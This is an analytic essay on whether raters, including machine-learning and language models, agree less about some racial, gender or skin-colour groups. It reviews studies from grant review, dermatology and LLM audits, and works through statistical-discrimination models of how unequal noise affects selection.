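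Even the result for redness is hard to interpret, because the coefficient of variation rises as the mean falls. If five clinicians score one patient's redness as 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the coefficient is 1.37. If they score another's as 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, it is 0.23, though they disagree by just as many points. A high coefficient for dark skin might mean that clinicians disagreed more about how red it was, or that most of them saw little redness.

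Some of the clinicians were used to dark skin. Two had trained in the Philippines, and one had trained in North Carolina, where about a third of patients were African American. A South African dermatologist with expertise in pigmented skin later scored the same photographs, and the four severity scores still mostly failed to correlate with each other for the darkest patients. The dermatologist also grouped the patients differently by skin colour, rating only two as mildly pigmented, whereas the first five clinicians had put seven in that group.

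Two years later, two of the same researchers took part in a better study. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison study of clinician‐rated atopic dermatitis outcome measures*, had five physicians examine 25 patients in person. They measured skin colour with an instrument that detects melanin, and compared 11 light-skinned patients with 14 whose skin was darker. This time they used EASI, oSCORAD and the IGA, a single overall judgement of severity:

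| Severity score | Light skin: ICC (95% interval) | Darker skin: ICC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EASI | 0.83 (0.66–0.94) | 0.77 (0.60–0.91) |
| oSCORAD | 0.68 (0.44–0.88) | 0.74 (0.54–0.89) |
| IGA | 0.80 (0.62–0.93) | 0.70 (0.49–0.87) |

Physicians agreed well when rating patients with darker skin and patients with lighter skin. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement, was somewhat lower for darker skin on two scores and somewhat higher on the third, and the intervals overlapped almost completely. Rating redness didn't add to the disagreement. The researchers had devised a greyscale to replace the redness item for patients with darker skin, but it barely changed the result for the Eczema Area and Severity Index (EASI), which was 0.78 instead of 0.77. They recommend EASI for patients of all skin colours.

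The first study's result may have been a false alarm caused by photographs, since lighting and cameras can hide redness, but the second study doesn't establish this. It changed several things at once, and its darker group ranged from intermediate to dark skin, so it may have included few patients like the four in the first study. It was also small, with 11 patients in one group and 14 in the other, each rated five times. At that size, a comparison of error variances would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if one group's variance were more than twice the other's. Zhao and colleagues showed that physicians can rate darker skin reliably with EASI, but not that they rate it as reliably as light skin.

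There seems to be little other evidence on eczema. According to *Ethnicity, Race and Skin Color*, a review of the challenges facing eczema trials, researchers have rarely compared the usual severity scores between patients of different races or skin colours. It cites the 2017 study as one of the few attempts.

Other skin conditions raise the same difficulty. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Assessing Skin Changes* covers studies of chronic venous insufficiency, in which poor circulation in the leg veins can discolour the skin. Only one of those studies measured agreement between raters, for 25 of its 104 participants, and found it nearly perfect (0.97). About 70 percent of that study's participants were African American, but it gave no separate figures by skin tone, so the result can't show whether raters agreed more for one group than another.

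Reliable ratings of dark skin could still be wrong. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Topical and Systemic Therapies for Atopic Dermatitis*, another review, scores based on redness can make eczema on dark skin seem milder than it is, which affects who gets into clinical trials. The five physicians in the 2017 study may have agreed partly because they all missed the same redness.

### What the comparisons have in common

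The comparisons by gender and skin colour vary widely in how small a difference they could have detected. The last column below gives the ratio of error variances that a standard F test would detect 80 percent of the time with each comparison's sample size. The ratio is a rough guide, since it assumes normally distributed errors and ignores adjustments for other characteristics.

| Comparison | People in each group | Result | Detectable ratio |
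|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, Austria (Mutz and colleagues) | 1,473 and 6,856 | No detectable gap | 1.1 |
| Women and men, NIH (Martinková and colleagues) | 574 and 1,310 | Larger errors for women; unclear after adjusting for career stage | 1.15 |
| Women and men, AIBS (Martinková and colleagues) | 25 and 47 | Undecided | 2.0 |
| Darker and light skin, in person (Zhao and colleagues) | 14 and 11 | Similar ICCs | 2.2 |
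| High and no pigmentation, photographs (Zhao and colleagues) | 4 and 7 | Much lower ICCs for dark skin | 3.5 |

Grant reviewers disagree a great deal, but they disagree about women and men to nearly the same extent after adjustment for career stage, field and similar characteristics. This conclusion is fairly definite, and two large datasets, one from the NIH and one from Austria, support it. Without those adjustments, the NIH data show a modest gap, and the Austrian analysis doesn't provide a comparison.

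It is less clear how far this carries over to other fields. A grant reviewer reads a long document in a standard format, often with a publication list that other reviewers can check, whereas a probation officer talks to someone for an hour and then judges their attitude. The interview leaves more room for a rater's reaction to the person's gender to affect the score, and for that reaction to vary between raters.

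There is hardly any evidence on whether inter-rater reliability differs by race. None of the five comparisons is by race, and skin colour in 43 eczema patients is a poor substitute. It would be a mistake to treat the null results for gender as evidence about race. At the NIH, for example, Black and White applicants received different average scores even when their applications were matched, so there is no good reason to assume that race and gender affect reviewers in the same way.

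The larger gaps are between insiders and outsiders in Spokane, between career stages at the NIH, and between research areas in Austria. In the first two cases, raters probably had less information about the group they agreed about less. Outsiders had letters from people the raters didn't know, and less experienced applicants had shorter track records. If redness on dark skin does cause disagreement, that would fit the same explanation, because the redness is harder to see. The Austrian gap may have another cause, since reviewers presumably have at least as much information about a biosciences proposal as about a humanities one.

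If missing information is the main cause, racial gaps in reliability should be largest where raters know least about the members of one group, for instance because their files contain less, their referees are unknown to the raters, or their interviews are in a second language. This is a guess based on two or three cases, but it is easy to test. An agency could record how complete each file is, send it to two raters, and check whether a gap between groups disappears among people with equally complete files.

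## When the rater is a machine-learning model

Ratings can still disagree when the rater is a computer. A fixed formula always gives the same prediction for the same record, but developers train formulas on samples of data, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different formula. A language model such as ChatGPT can even answer the same question differently when someone asks it twice. Researchers can treat each trained version, or each answer, as a rating and measure how well the ratings agree, and whether they agree less about members of some racial or gender groups.

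### Each run as a rater

When two officers rate a man, their records differ and the formula stays the same, which gives the predictions f(x_r(i)) and f(x_s(i)). When two trained models rate him, the record stays the same and the formula changes, which gives f_r(x(i)) and f_s(x(i)). This makes one step of Räz's argument unnecessary. He had to assume that the distance d compares people and not their records, because the officers' records were different. Two models use the same record, so d is 0 on either view, and different predictions are a breach. (As with the officers, the breach appears only when someone compares two rules.)

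Suppose a model, or a set of models, rates one person B times, with B₁ "high" predictions and B₀ "low" ones. Of the B(B − 1)/2 pairs of runs, B₀B₁ disagree, so the share of pairs that agree is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If seven of ten runs give "high", 24 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, a share of 0.53. With many runs, this share can't fall much below 0.5, because about half the pairs agree even when the runs split equally.

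The average of this share over a group equals the mean observed agreement across all pairs of runs. One minus that average is again the rate of breaches.

### Models trained on different samples

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, call the share of model pairs that agree "self-consistency". They set aside part of a dataset for testing and drew 101 training sets at random from the rest, so that each set left out some people and included others more than once. They trained a model on each set, had all 101 models classify the same test cases, and repeated this for several divisions of the data.

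The paper's opening illustration applies multiple models to the COMPAS data (100 according to the main text, 10 according to the appendix). All of them predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but only half predicted that a second defendant would. The second defendant's prediction therefore depends on which model the developer happened to train.

The table gives the share of people whose self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning more than about 15 percent of the models gave the less common answer about them. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees.

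| What the models predicted | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Non-White / White | 23.2% / 22.1% | 53.9% / 53.6% |
| High income (Old Adult, US census data) | Women / men | 1.8% / 4.4% | 11.2% / 28.4% |
| Credit card default (Taiwan) | Women / men | 2.1% / 2.5% | 24.0% / 28.1% |
| Public health insurance (California) | Non-White / White | 1.5% / 1.4% | 50.0% / 46.4% |

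Cooper and colleagues report rarely observing systematic differences between groups. Only the income data show a large gap, where the models were less consistent about men. They measure each gap as the area between the two groups' cumulative curves, which equals the gap in observed agreement if the curves don't cross. For random forests on the COMPAS data, the area is 0.007, or less than one percentage point. For the income data, the paper gives 0.127 in one place and 0.063 in another, for what appear to be the same forests. The smaller figure fits the shares in the table better.

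The forests predicted a high income for 9.8 percent of women and 29.8 percent of men. Two sets of random guesses at those rates would agree for about 82 percent of women and 58 percent of men. This difference could explain why the predictions for women were more consistent, even if the models were no better at identifying high earners among women than among men.

The COMPAS result is more surprising next to Räz's simulation, which used the same 6,167 defendants. When Räz added errors to the records, more non-White than White defendants got a different prediction. When Cooper and colleagues changed the training data, the two groups were affected almost equally, even with logistic regression, the method Räz used. This is weak evidence against the idea that more non-White defendants were close to the cut-off, since people close to it should be sensitive to both kinds of change. But the two studies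 encoded the features differently, and the changes may have moved people's scores by different amounts.

The choice of method made a much bigger difference than race. On the COMPAS data, random forests left more than twice as many people below 0.75 as logistic regression did, and were slightly less accurate. Combining models can reduce the problem. When Cooper and colleagues replaced each forest with the majority vote of 51 forests, the share of people below 0.75 in the income data fell to 2.0 percent for women and 5.4 percent for men.

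*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that many equally accurate models can exist and still make mostly the same predictions, so the problem may be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

### Language models asked more than once

How much a language model's answers vary depends heavily on the task and the settings. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, put 499 cases to one model twice with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and only two ratings changed. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* gave models the same difficult hospital case five times, and some models changed their recommendation up to 40 percent of the time.

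Most studies of race and gender compare a model's average scores between groups, which does not show whether the model is less consistent about one group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, one Black and one White, who differ only in name. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that résumés altered to suggest an Asian applicant scored 0.29 points higher than the originals with one model and 0.36 points lower with another. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models scored résumés with race- or gender-coded names lower than nameless control résumés, while others scored them higher. For essays, *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that scoring errors mostly differed little by gender.

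A model's decisions can differ very little between groups on average and still change when the same facts are worded differently. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used language models to rewrite consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different ages, education, class and location. Three AI systems then decided whether each writer should get money. Average differences between groups were at most half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system. An average can hide these changes because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, even though each shift affects an individual's result.

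Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision. This cut one system's average gaps by education and class by about 90 percent but had no detectable effect on its instability. The study didn't vary race or gender, and it didn't compare instability across groups.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients in pain that varied by race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. They also measured how often a model gave a different answer to an identical prompt, which they call the noise floor. If an answer changes when the patient's race changes, that means little unless such changes happen more often than the noise floor. They report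 the noise floor for each configuration but not for each patient group, although their data should allow a comparison between groups.

The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than the patient's identity did. The White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* similarly reports that three models' diagnoses from dental X-rays agreed barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa between 0.009 and 0.159), even when the prompt didn't mention the patient's race or sex.

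### Agreement between models by race and sex

Few studies seem to directly compare agreement by the race or sex of the person rated. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote deliberately ambiguous descriptions of a patient who might have anorexia, changed only the demographic details at the top, and asked ten models for a diagnosis. They calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for each group.

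Kappa depends on how common each diagnosis is, and the models diagnosed the groups very differently. The study doesn't report observed agreement by group, but its figures allow an estimate. The table gives ranges because the study doesn't break down the less common diagnoses within each group.

| Patients | Fleiss' kappa | Estimated observed agreement | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
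|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.41 | 56–63% | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 0.30 | 60–62% | 16% | 62% |
| Latino or Latina | 0.48 | 76–77% | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 0.13 | 40–46% | 46% | about 15% |
| Men | 0.31 | 55–57% | 30% | 49% |
| Women | 0.45 | 60–66% | 18% | 37% |

The models were clearly less reliable for Black than for White patients when measured by kappa, but there was little or no difference in observed agreement, so the gap is probably an artifact of kappa. Agreement about Asian patients was low on both measures, which is harder to attribute to the choice of statistic. An Asian patient's diagnosis depended more on which model the clinician used.

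The models agreed most on Latino and Latina patients, largely because they diagnosed depression in 71 percent of these cases. These patients had the same symptoms as everyone else, so the high agreement offers them little reassurance, since a shared stereotype would produce the same pattern.

The evidence is thin, however. All the descriptions were versions of three short texts about one possible illness, and the study gives no uncertainty intervals for the group figures. Some of the models, such as GPT-3.5, were already outdated. The study also compares models with each other, so it can't show whether any single model, asked repeatedly, is less consistent about one group.

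### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would start with several hundred real or realistic cases, such as résumés, essays or medical notes. Researchers would give each case several identities, using many names per group so that one unusual name couldn't skew the result. They would then run each version through the same model 20 times, calculate the share of pairs of runs that disagree, and compare the groups case by case.

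Young and Matthews gave each identity the same random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices, so that chance wouldn't obscure the effect of identity. Here the aim is to measure the variation due to chance, so the 20 runs need different seeds. The runs should also use the temperature the organisation uses in practice, since at zero the ratings may hardly vary.

The researchers should repeat the whole study with reworded instructions and with other models, and report the variation from each source separately. If they reword the cases themselves, someone has to check that the facts stayed the same. In Priest's study, one AI auditor judged that rewording had changed a fact that could affect the decision in 3.3 percent of the complaints, and another put the figure at 11.7 percent.

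Reports of disagreement between runs should also include how often each group gets a "high" rating. If a name raises the chance of "high" from 10 to 30 percent, the rate of disagreement between runs rises from 18 to 42 percent. The extra disagreements are real breaches of individual fairness, but they come from a shift in the average rating, and a developer would need to know that to fix them.

This would be cheap. Suppose the difference in disagreement between two identities has a standard deviation of 0.15 across cases, which is a guess. Then 450 cases would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of two percentage points. Running each case 20 times for each of eight identities would take 72,000 requests. At the price Young and Matthews paid for GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model, those requests would cost about $15 if the cases were as short as theirs.

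Changing only the name gives every group equally good files, so if real files contain less about one group, the experiment would miss any inconsistency that results. The researchers would therefore also need to run the model repeatedly on real files from each group.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence of fairness

Even if the experiment found that a model was almost perfectly consistent about everyone, its ratings could still be wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, a single score was dependable enough by the usual standard for nine of twelve models. But the scores were wrong in a direction that differed from model to model, so averaging repeated scores made them more precise without correcting the error.

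Asking a different model is a better check, but still a limited one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that in one dataset, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If the questions had four options and wrong answers were random, that figure would be 33 percent. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A second model may therefore become less useful for finding the remaining mistakes as models improve.

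Developers also train models in similar ways after the initial training on text, which can make the models' decisions more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose which of two job applicants to call back, before and after this later training. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6 percent before the later training to 17.3 percent after it. If the models had decided independently, each rejecting half the applicants, the share would have been about 1 percent.

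Some of this agreement is probably legitimate. Bone and colleagues found that the later training made decisions depend more on qualifications, and they attribute most of the rise in exclusion to this change. But exclusion was also unequal, ranging from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across groups defined by race, gender and age. The main difference was by age, with rates of 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants slightly, so this isn't evidence of exclusion that disadvantages either group.

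In the extreme case, every employer uses the same model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified men and 20 percent of qualified women. If their mistakes are independent, practically nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model, and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant, 10 percent of the qualified men and 20 percent of the qualified women are rejected everywhere they apply. The total number of wrong rejections is the same, but they now all fall on the same people. Any two employers would agree about every applicant, so a reliability study would find no gap in agreement between women and men.

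## What lower reliability does to the members of a group

Less reliable ratings can raise or lower a group's chances of selection, depending on how the selector uses the scores. In an invented example, an employer scores job applicants whose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among both men and women. The reliability of a single score (its ICC) is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, which implies an error variance of 0.25 for men and 1 for women.

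### Two ways to use the same scores

Only 3.7 percent of the men but 7.9 percent of the women get a job if the employer hires everyone who scores above 2. Errors add to the spread of the scores, and the women's errors are larger, so the men's scores have a variance of 1.25 and the women's a variance of 2. The cut-off is therefore 2/√1.25 = 1.79 standard deviations above the mean for men, but only 2/√2 = 1.41 for women. The larger errors give a larger share of women very high scores, and also very low ones.

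An employer who knew this would trust a woman's high score less. The best estimate of someone's true quality pulls the score towards the group's mean:

estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

A score of 2.5 gives an estimate of 2.0 for a man and 1.25 for a woman. If the employer hires everyone with an estimate above 1.5, a man needs a score above 1.875 and a woman needs one above 3. Now 4.7 percent of the men and 1.7 percent of the women pass. Although the scores are the same as before, women go from over-represented to under-represented.

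These rates don't show who gains and loses within each group. The next table gives the chance of getting a job for people of a given true quality:

| True quality | Scores above 2: man | Scores above 2: woman | Estimates above 1.5: man | Estimates above 1.5: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 2.3% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 16% |
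| 3 | 98% | 84% | 99% | 50% |

When the employer uses raw scores, noise helps women whose true quality is below 2 and hurts those whose true quality is above 2. When the employer uses estimates instead, women with a true quality above 0.75 are less likely to pass than equally good men. Nearly everyone with a realistic chance of a job is above that level. The gap is widest at a true quality of about 2.5, where 89 percent of men and 31 percent of women pass.

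*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) calls this difference between equally skilled people the "individual fairness gap". It models colleges that accept fewer than half their applicants and make the best possible estimates of skill. The paper proves that highly skilled applicants from the group with noisier applications are less likely to get in, and that the gap shrinks towards zero only for the extremely skilled. The colleges fully correct for any systematic underrating of a group, so noise alone produces this result. This measure compares different people who are equally skilled, which Räz's discrete distance can't do.

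### How economists came to the problem

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) describes employers who do not dislike Black or female workers but use race or sex to predict how well someone will do the job, which economists call statistical discrimination. Most of the paper concerns employers who believe that the groups differ in average quality or in how much quality varies. Unequal test error comes up only near the end, as "a further case" in which employers give less weight to Black applicants' scores because they consider those scores less reliable.

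Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected that lower reliability doesn't lower a group's average pay. Suppose employers hire everyone and pay each person according to their estimated quality, and true quality averages 0 in both groups. A person's estimate is then, on average, their true quality multiplied by their group's reliability, here 0.5 for women and 0.8 for men. A woman with a true quality of 2 gets 1.0 and an equally good man gets 1.6. At a true quality of −2, the woman gets −1.0 and the man −1.6, so she does better. The estimates average 0 in each group, so women and men earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain use the term "group discrimination" only when a group's average pay is out of line with its average productivity.

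Aigner and Cain found two ways in which a less reliably tested group could still lose on average. One is that cautious employers might pay less for someone whose quality is uncertain. In the example, the variance in quality that remains once the employer knows the score is 0.2 for men and 0.5 for women. They doubted that this could explain much, partly because large firms can absorb such risks and less cautious employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers.

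Lower reliability can also affect a group's members through a hiring cut-off. In the most extreme case, a test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and firms hire only people whose expected productivity is above average. Half the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do, though both groups are equally productive.

A similar loss can occur without a cut-off if employers use scores to assign people to jobs. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018) models firms that observe a signal of each worker's skill before assigning them a task. Suppose everyone produces 0 in a routine job and an amount equal to their true quality in a skilled job, and the employer places and pays each person according to their estimated quality. Average pay is then √(reliability/2π), or 0.36 for the men and 0.28 for the women. The men's average is higher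 because the employer has better information about them and so places more of them in the job where they produce more.

These models assume that employers know how reliable the scores are. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) considers selectors who don't know this, or who refuse to use group membership, and so take the highest scores. It proves in general that when fewer than half the candidates are selected, using raw scores favours the group with noisier ratings, while using the best estimates of candidates' quality favours the other group. When more than half are selected, both effects reverse.

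They also ask what happens if the selector must accept the same share of each group. For a fair comparison, each rule has to hire the same number of people. With equally many men and women in the example, and jobs for 5.8 percent of them, the results are:

| Who gets the jobs | Men hired | Women hired | Average true quality of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 3.7% | 7.9% | 1.52 |
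| Highest scores in each group, in equal shares | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.60 |
| Highest estimates | 7.9% | 3.7% | 1.63 |

Requiring equal shares improves on selecting by raw scores because it replaces some women whose scores were too high by chance with men who are better on average. Emelianov and colleagues prove that the requirement always improves on raw scores in their model if the employer selects only once, but not always if the employer makes a shortlist first. According to *On fair selection in the presence of implicit and differential variance* (2022), the requirement lowers quality if the selector knows how noisy each group's scores are, but only by a limited amount. In the example, quality falls by 0.03 points.

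However, equal shares don't give equally good people equal chances. Under this rule, a man with a true quality of 2 would have a 68 percent chance of a job, while a woman with the same quality would have a 41 percent chance. Garg and colleagues likewise note that affirmative action can't fully solve the problem, because it doesn't help a college identify which disadvantaged applicants are qualified.

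Unequal noise may also affect what people do before anyone rates them. If employers use estimates, a one-point improvement in true quality raises the estimate by 0.8 for a man and 0.5 for a woman, so women have less reason to invest in training. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models candidates who choose how much effort to make. The groups differ in noise and in how burdensome effort is, and discrimination disappears if the groups become equal in both.

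### If the errors balance out

The errors in the example raise as many scores as they lower, so one might think of a reliability gap as bad luck and good luck in equal measure. But a cut-off upsets the balance. In each group, about 23 people in 1,000 have a true quality above 2. When the employer uses raw scores, errors have these effects:

| Per 1,000 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly above the cut-off | 20 | 64 |
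| Wrongly below the cut-off | 6 | 8 |

If scores above 2 lead to a job, errors help eight times as many women as they hurt. If the number of jobs is fixed, though, each person who gets one through a lucky error takes it from someone else. If the scores measure risk and those above 2 count as "high", errors give that label to 64 women in 1,000, compared with 20 men in 1,000. The same reliability gap could therefore help women when an employer uses the scores and harm them when a parole board does.

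Even if the gains and losses did balance, they would go to different people. A woman with a true quality of 3 who doesn't get the job isn't compensated when another woman with a true quality of 1 gets it. Aigner and Cain's result about average pay is correct, but it doesn't address her complaint. Phelps, whose theory critics sometimes read as an excuse for employers, wrote that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". On Räz's view, the unreliable rating is unfair to the rejected woman as an individual.

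Noisy raw scores double a woman's chance of a job, so a woman who knew nothing about her own quality would have no reason to object to them. That defends noisy scores only if fairness depends solely on people's chances before the rating. Even then the defence seems weak in practice, because most people know something about how good they are, and strong candidates can tell that they have more to lose. It also fails when the employer uses estimates instead of raw scores, because noise then lowers women's chances overall.

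### Whether a reliability gap is discrimination

Räz distinguishes two ways a gap can arise. A rater may intentionally treat members of a group differently because of their group, which he calls direct discrimination. Or raters may make the same mistakes about everyone, with different consequences because the groups' features differ, for example when more members of one group are near a cut-off. He thinks the raters in the second case haven't directly discriminated against anyone, but the differences may still call for a remedy. Whether they do depends on the context, since groups' base rates can differ for reasons other than past injustice.

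He refers to a 2013 book by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, *Born Free and Equal?*, for a standard account of discrimination. Roughly, to discriminate against someone on that account is to treat them worse than others because they belong to a socially salient group, such as a race or gender. The treatment has to be worse, not just different, because otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, white people would also have been victims of discrimination under racial segregation in the American South.

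Räz's two cases leave out a third that may be more common than either. Raters may try equally hard with everyone and still make larger errors about one group because they know less about its members. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that recruiters for top jobs may judge women less precisely because they have seen few women in such jobs. Only one of France's 40 largest listed companies had a woman as chief executive between 2016 and 2020. The raters in Spokane probably had a similar problem with outsiders. This needn't have been intentional, but their errors about outsiders really were larger, so it would be wrong to blame the gap on the cut-off or the formula.

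The employer who uses estimates fits the definition of discrimination better than these raters do. That employer hires a man with a score of 2.5 and rejects a woman with the same score because she is a woman. An audit study, in which researchers send out identical applications under male and female names, would detect this. It wouldn't detect that the best women are still less likely to get a job than equally good men under the raw-score rule. Aigner and Cain would disagree that treating equal scores differently is economic discrimination. They argue that a score is only an indicator of productivity, and that discrimination depends on whether equally productive people get equal pay.

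Defenders of the estimates could also appeal to calibration, which requires that people with the same result have the same average true quality, whatever their group. The estimates are calibrated, since men and women with an estimate of 1.5 both have an average true quality of 1.5. Raw scores are not, because the average true quality of people who score 2 is 1.6 for men and 1.0 for women.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that fairness doesn't require calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job. Because of past sexism, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A committee correctly judges 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 90 percent of the unqualified ones, whatever their gender. About 84 percent of the men it judges qualified really are, compared with only 27 percent of the women. The committee's judgements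 are badly calibrated, yet an audit study would find no bias, and most people wouldn't think the men had a complaint.

Lippert-Rasmussen then asks who would have a complaint under each procedure. Calibration would help some men, most of them unqualified, and hurt some qualified women. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter. His example also differs from the one here, because his committee is equally accurate about both groups and the groups differ in how many are qualified. But the argument shows that an employer can't defend the use of estimates just by pointing out that they are calibrated. A woman with a true quality of 2, whose chance is 16 percent when an equally good man's is 60 percent, has a serious complaint too.

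The law professor Zatz (2016) argues that intentional and unintentional discrimination cause individuals the same injury, which is harm at work because of their race, sex or another protected status. American employment law separates "disparate treatment", where an employer treats people differently because of their group, from "disparate impact", where a neutral practice has unequal results. For Zatz, a difference between groups is evidence that some individuals have suffered this injury. On this view, an equal rate of mistakes is no defence if the mistakes make more women lose their jobs because they are women.

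That argument is weaker under constitutional law. In a 1976 case that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the Supreme Court held that a law's disproportionate impact on one race is relevant, but isn't enough by itself to make the law unconstitutional. Federal hiring guidelines are stricter about results. Under their four-fifths rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Both employers in the example would fail, because the men's rate is 47 percent of the women's with raw scores, and the women's rate is 36 percent of the men's with estimates.

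Räz's distinction matters for deciding whom to blame and what to change. If raters are careless or prejudiced about one group, an agency should train or replace them. But training raters to treat both groups alike won't help if the cut-off turns equal errors into unequal results. The distinction matters much less to the person being rated, because a man whom a different officer would have rated "low" has the same grievance whether or not his officer meant any harm.

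### More raters and better ratings

Some readers of Phelps conclude that noisy information is unfortunate but unavoidable. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, points out that newer models often treat the way employers learn about workers as something they choose. An agency can choose too, and the most obvious option is to average several ratings. If the errors are independent, averaging n ratings raises reliability from R, the figure for a single rating, to

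Rₙ = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several ratings. Averaging three ratings with a reliability of 0.5 each gives 1.5/2 = 0.75, and averaging two with a reliability of 0.6 each gives 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Raising the reliability of each rating from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore reduces the number of raters needed to reach 0.75 from three to two.

Here is what extra raters would do for 100 men and 100 women in the example, if the employer hires people with estimates above 1.5:

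| Raters | Total ratings | Reliability: men / women | Chance of a job at true quality 2: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 200 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 60% / 16% |
| Two for everyone | 400 | 0.89 / 0.67 | 81% / 36% |
| One per man, three per woman | 400 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 60% / 50% |
| One per man, four per woman | 500 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 60% / 60% |

Giving everyone a second rater helps good candidates of both sexes, but the gap between good men and good women is then 45 percentage points, slightly more than before. Distributing the same 400 ratings so that each woman gets three reduces the gap to 10 points. If each woman gets four, the gap disappears. Raw scores and estimates then rank everyone in the same order, so there is no longer a dispute over which to use.

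The objection to giving women extra raters is that men would get a worse procedure because they are men. A man with a true quality of 2 could reasonably say that a second rater would have raised his chance from 60 to 81 percent. A public agency that assigned extra raters by race would also have to defend the policy in court, since American judges scrutinise government policies that treat people differently by race. A better rule would assign extra raters according to the cause of the noise. Anyone with little information on file or unfamiliar referees could get them, whatever their group. The Spokane researchers proposed something similar for outsiders.

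Adding raters for everyone avoids that objection, but it costs more and can put people off if each rating requires another interview or test. Garg and colleagues analyse this problem for college admissions tests. A test adds information, which may help applicants whose schools and referees the college doesn't know, but it excludes people who can't take it. The paper cites research finding that for every ten poor students who get college-ready scores, another five would do so but never take a test. Whether requiring a test helps or harms the disadvantaged group depends on how informative the rest of the application is and how many people the test keeps out.

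Limiting second ratings to people near the cut-off saves money. If the employer hires on raw scores above 2 and orders a second rating for anyone between 1 and 3, 18 percent of the men and 22 percent of the women need one. But this is unfair to women whose first rating was far too low. A woman with a true quality of 2 has a 16 percent chance of scoring below 1 and never getting a second rating, compared with 2 percent for an equally good man. To equalise these chances, the range would have to be twice as wide for women, from 0 to 4, and half the women would need a second rating. The employer should also re-rate people on both sides of the cut-off. Re-rating only those who failed, and letting them pass on either score, would give them a second chance that depends partly on luck.

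All these plans rely on raters making independent errors. Suppose half the error variance for women comes from gaps in their files, which affect every rater in the same way. Three raters would then reach a reliability of only 0.60 instead of 0.75, and adding more raters could never raise it above 0.67.

Clearer criteria and fuller files can reduce errors that remain after averaging ratings. They also improve the ratings of later applicants without requiring more raters. Aigner and Cain suggest adapting tests to groups, much as employers have tested foreign workers in their own language. But an agency trying to make its criteria clearer may keep only the criteria that are easy to check. For example, a rule that counts certificates but not skill in dealing with people may disadvantage a group with less access to courses. More precise criteria can also encourage applicants to tailor their answers.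 In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), members of groups with noisier signals are less likely to be approved, but a selector may still prefer to invite applications from them because they behave less strategically.

An agency that knows less about one group would probably do best to get the missing information first, for instance by asking unfamiliar referees the same specific questions as familiar ones. It can then use its extra ratings for the people whose files still contain little information.
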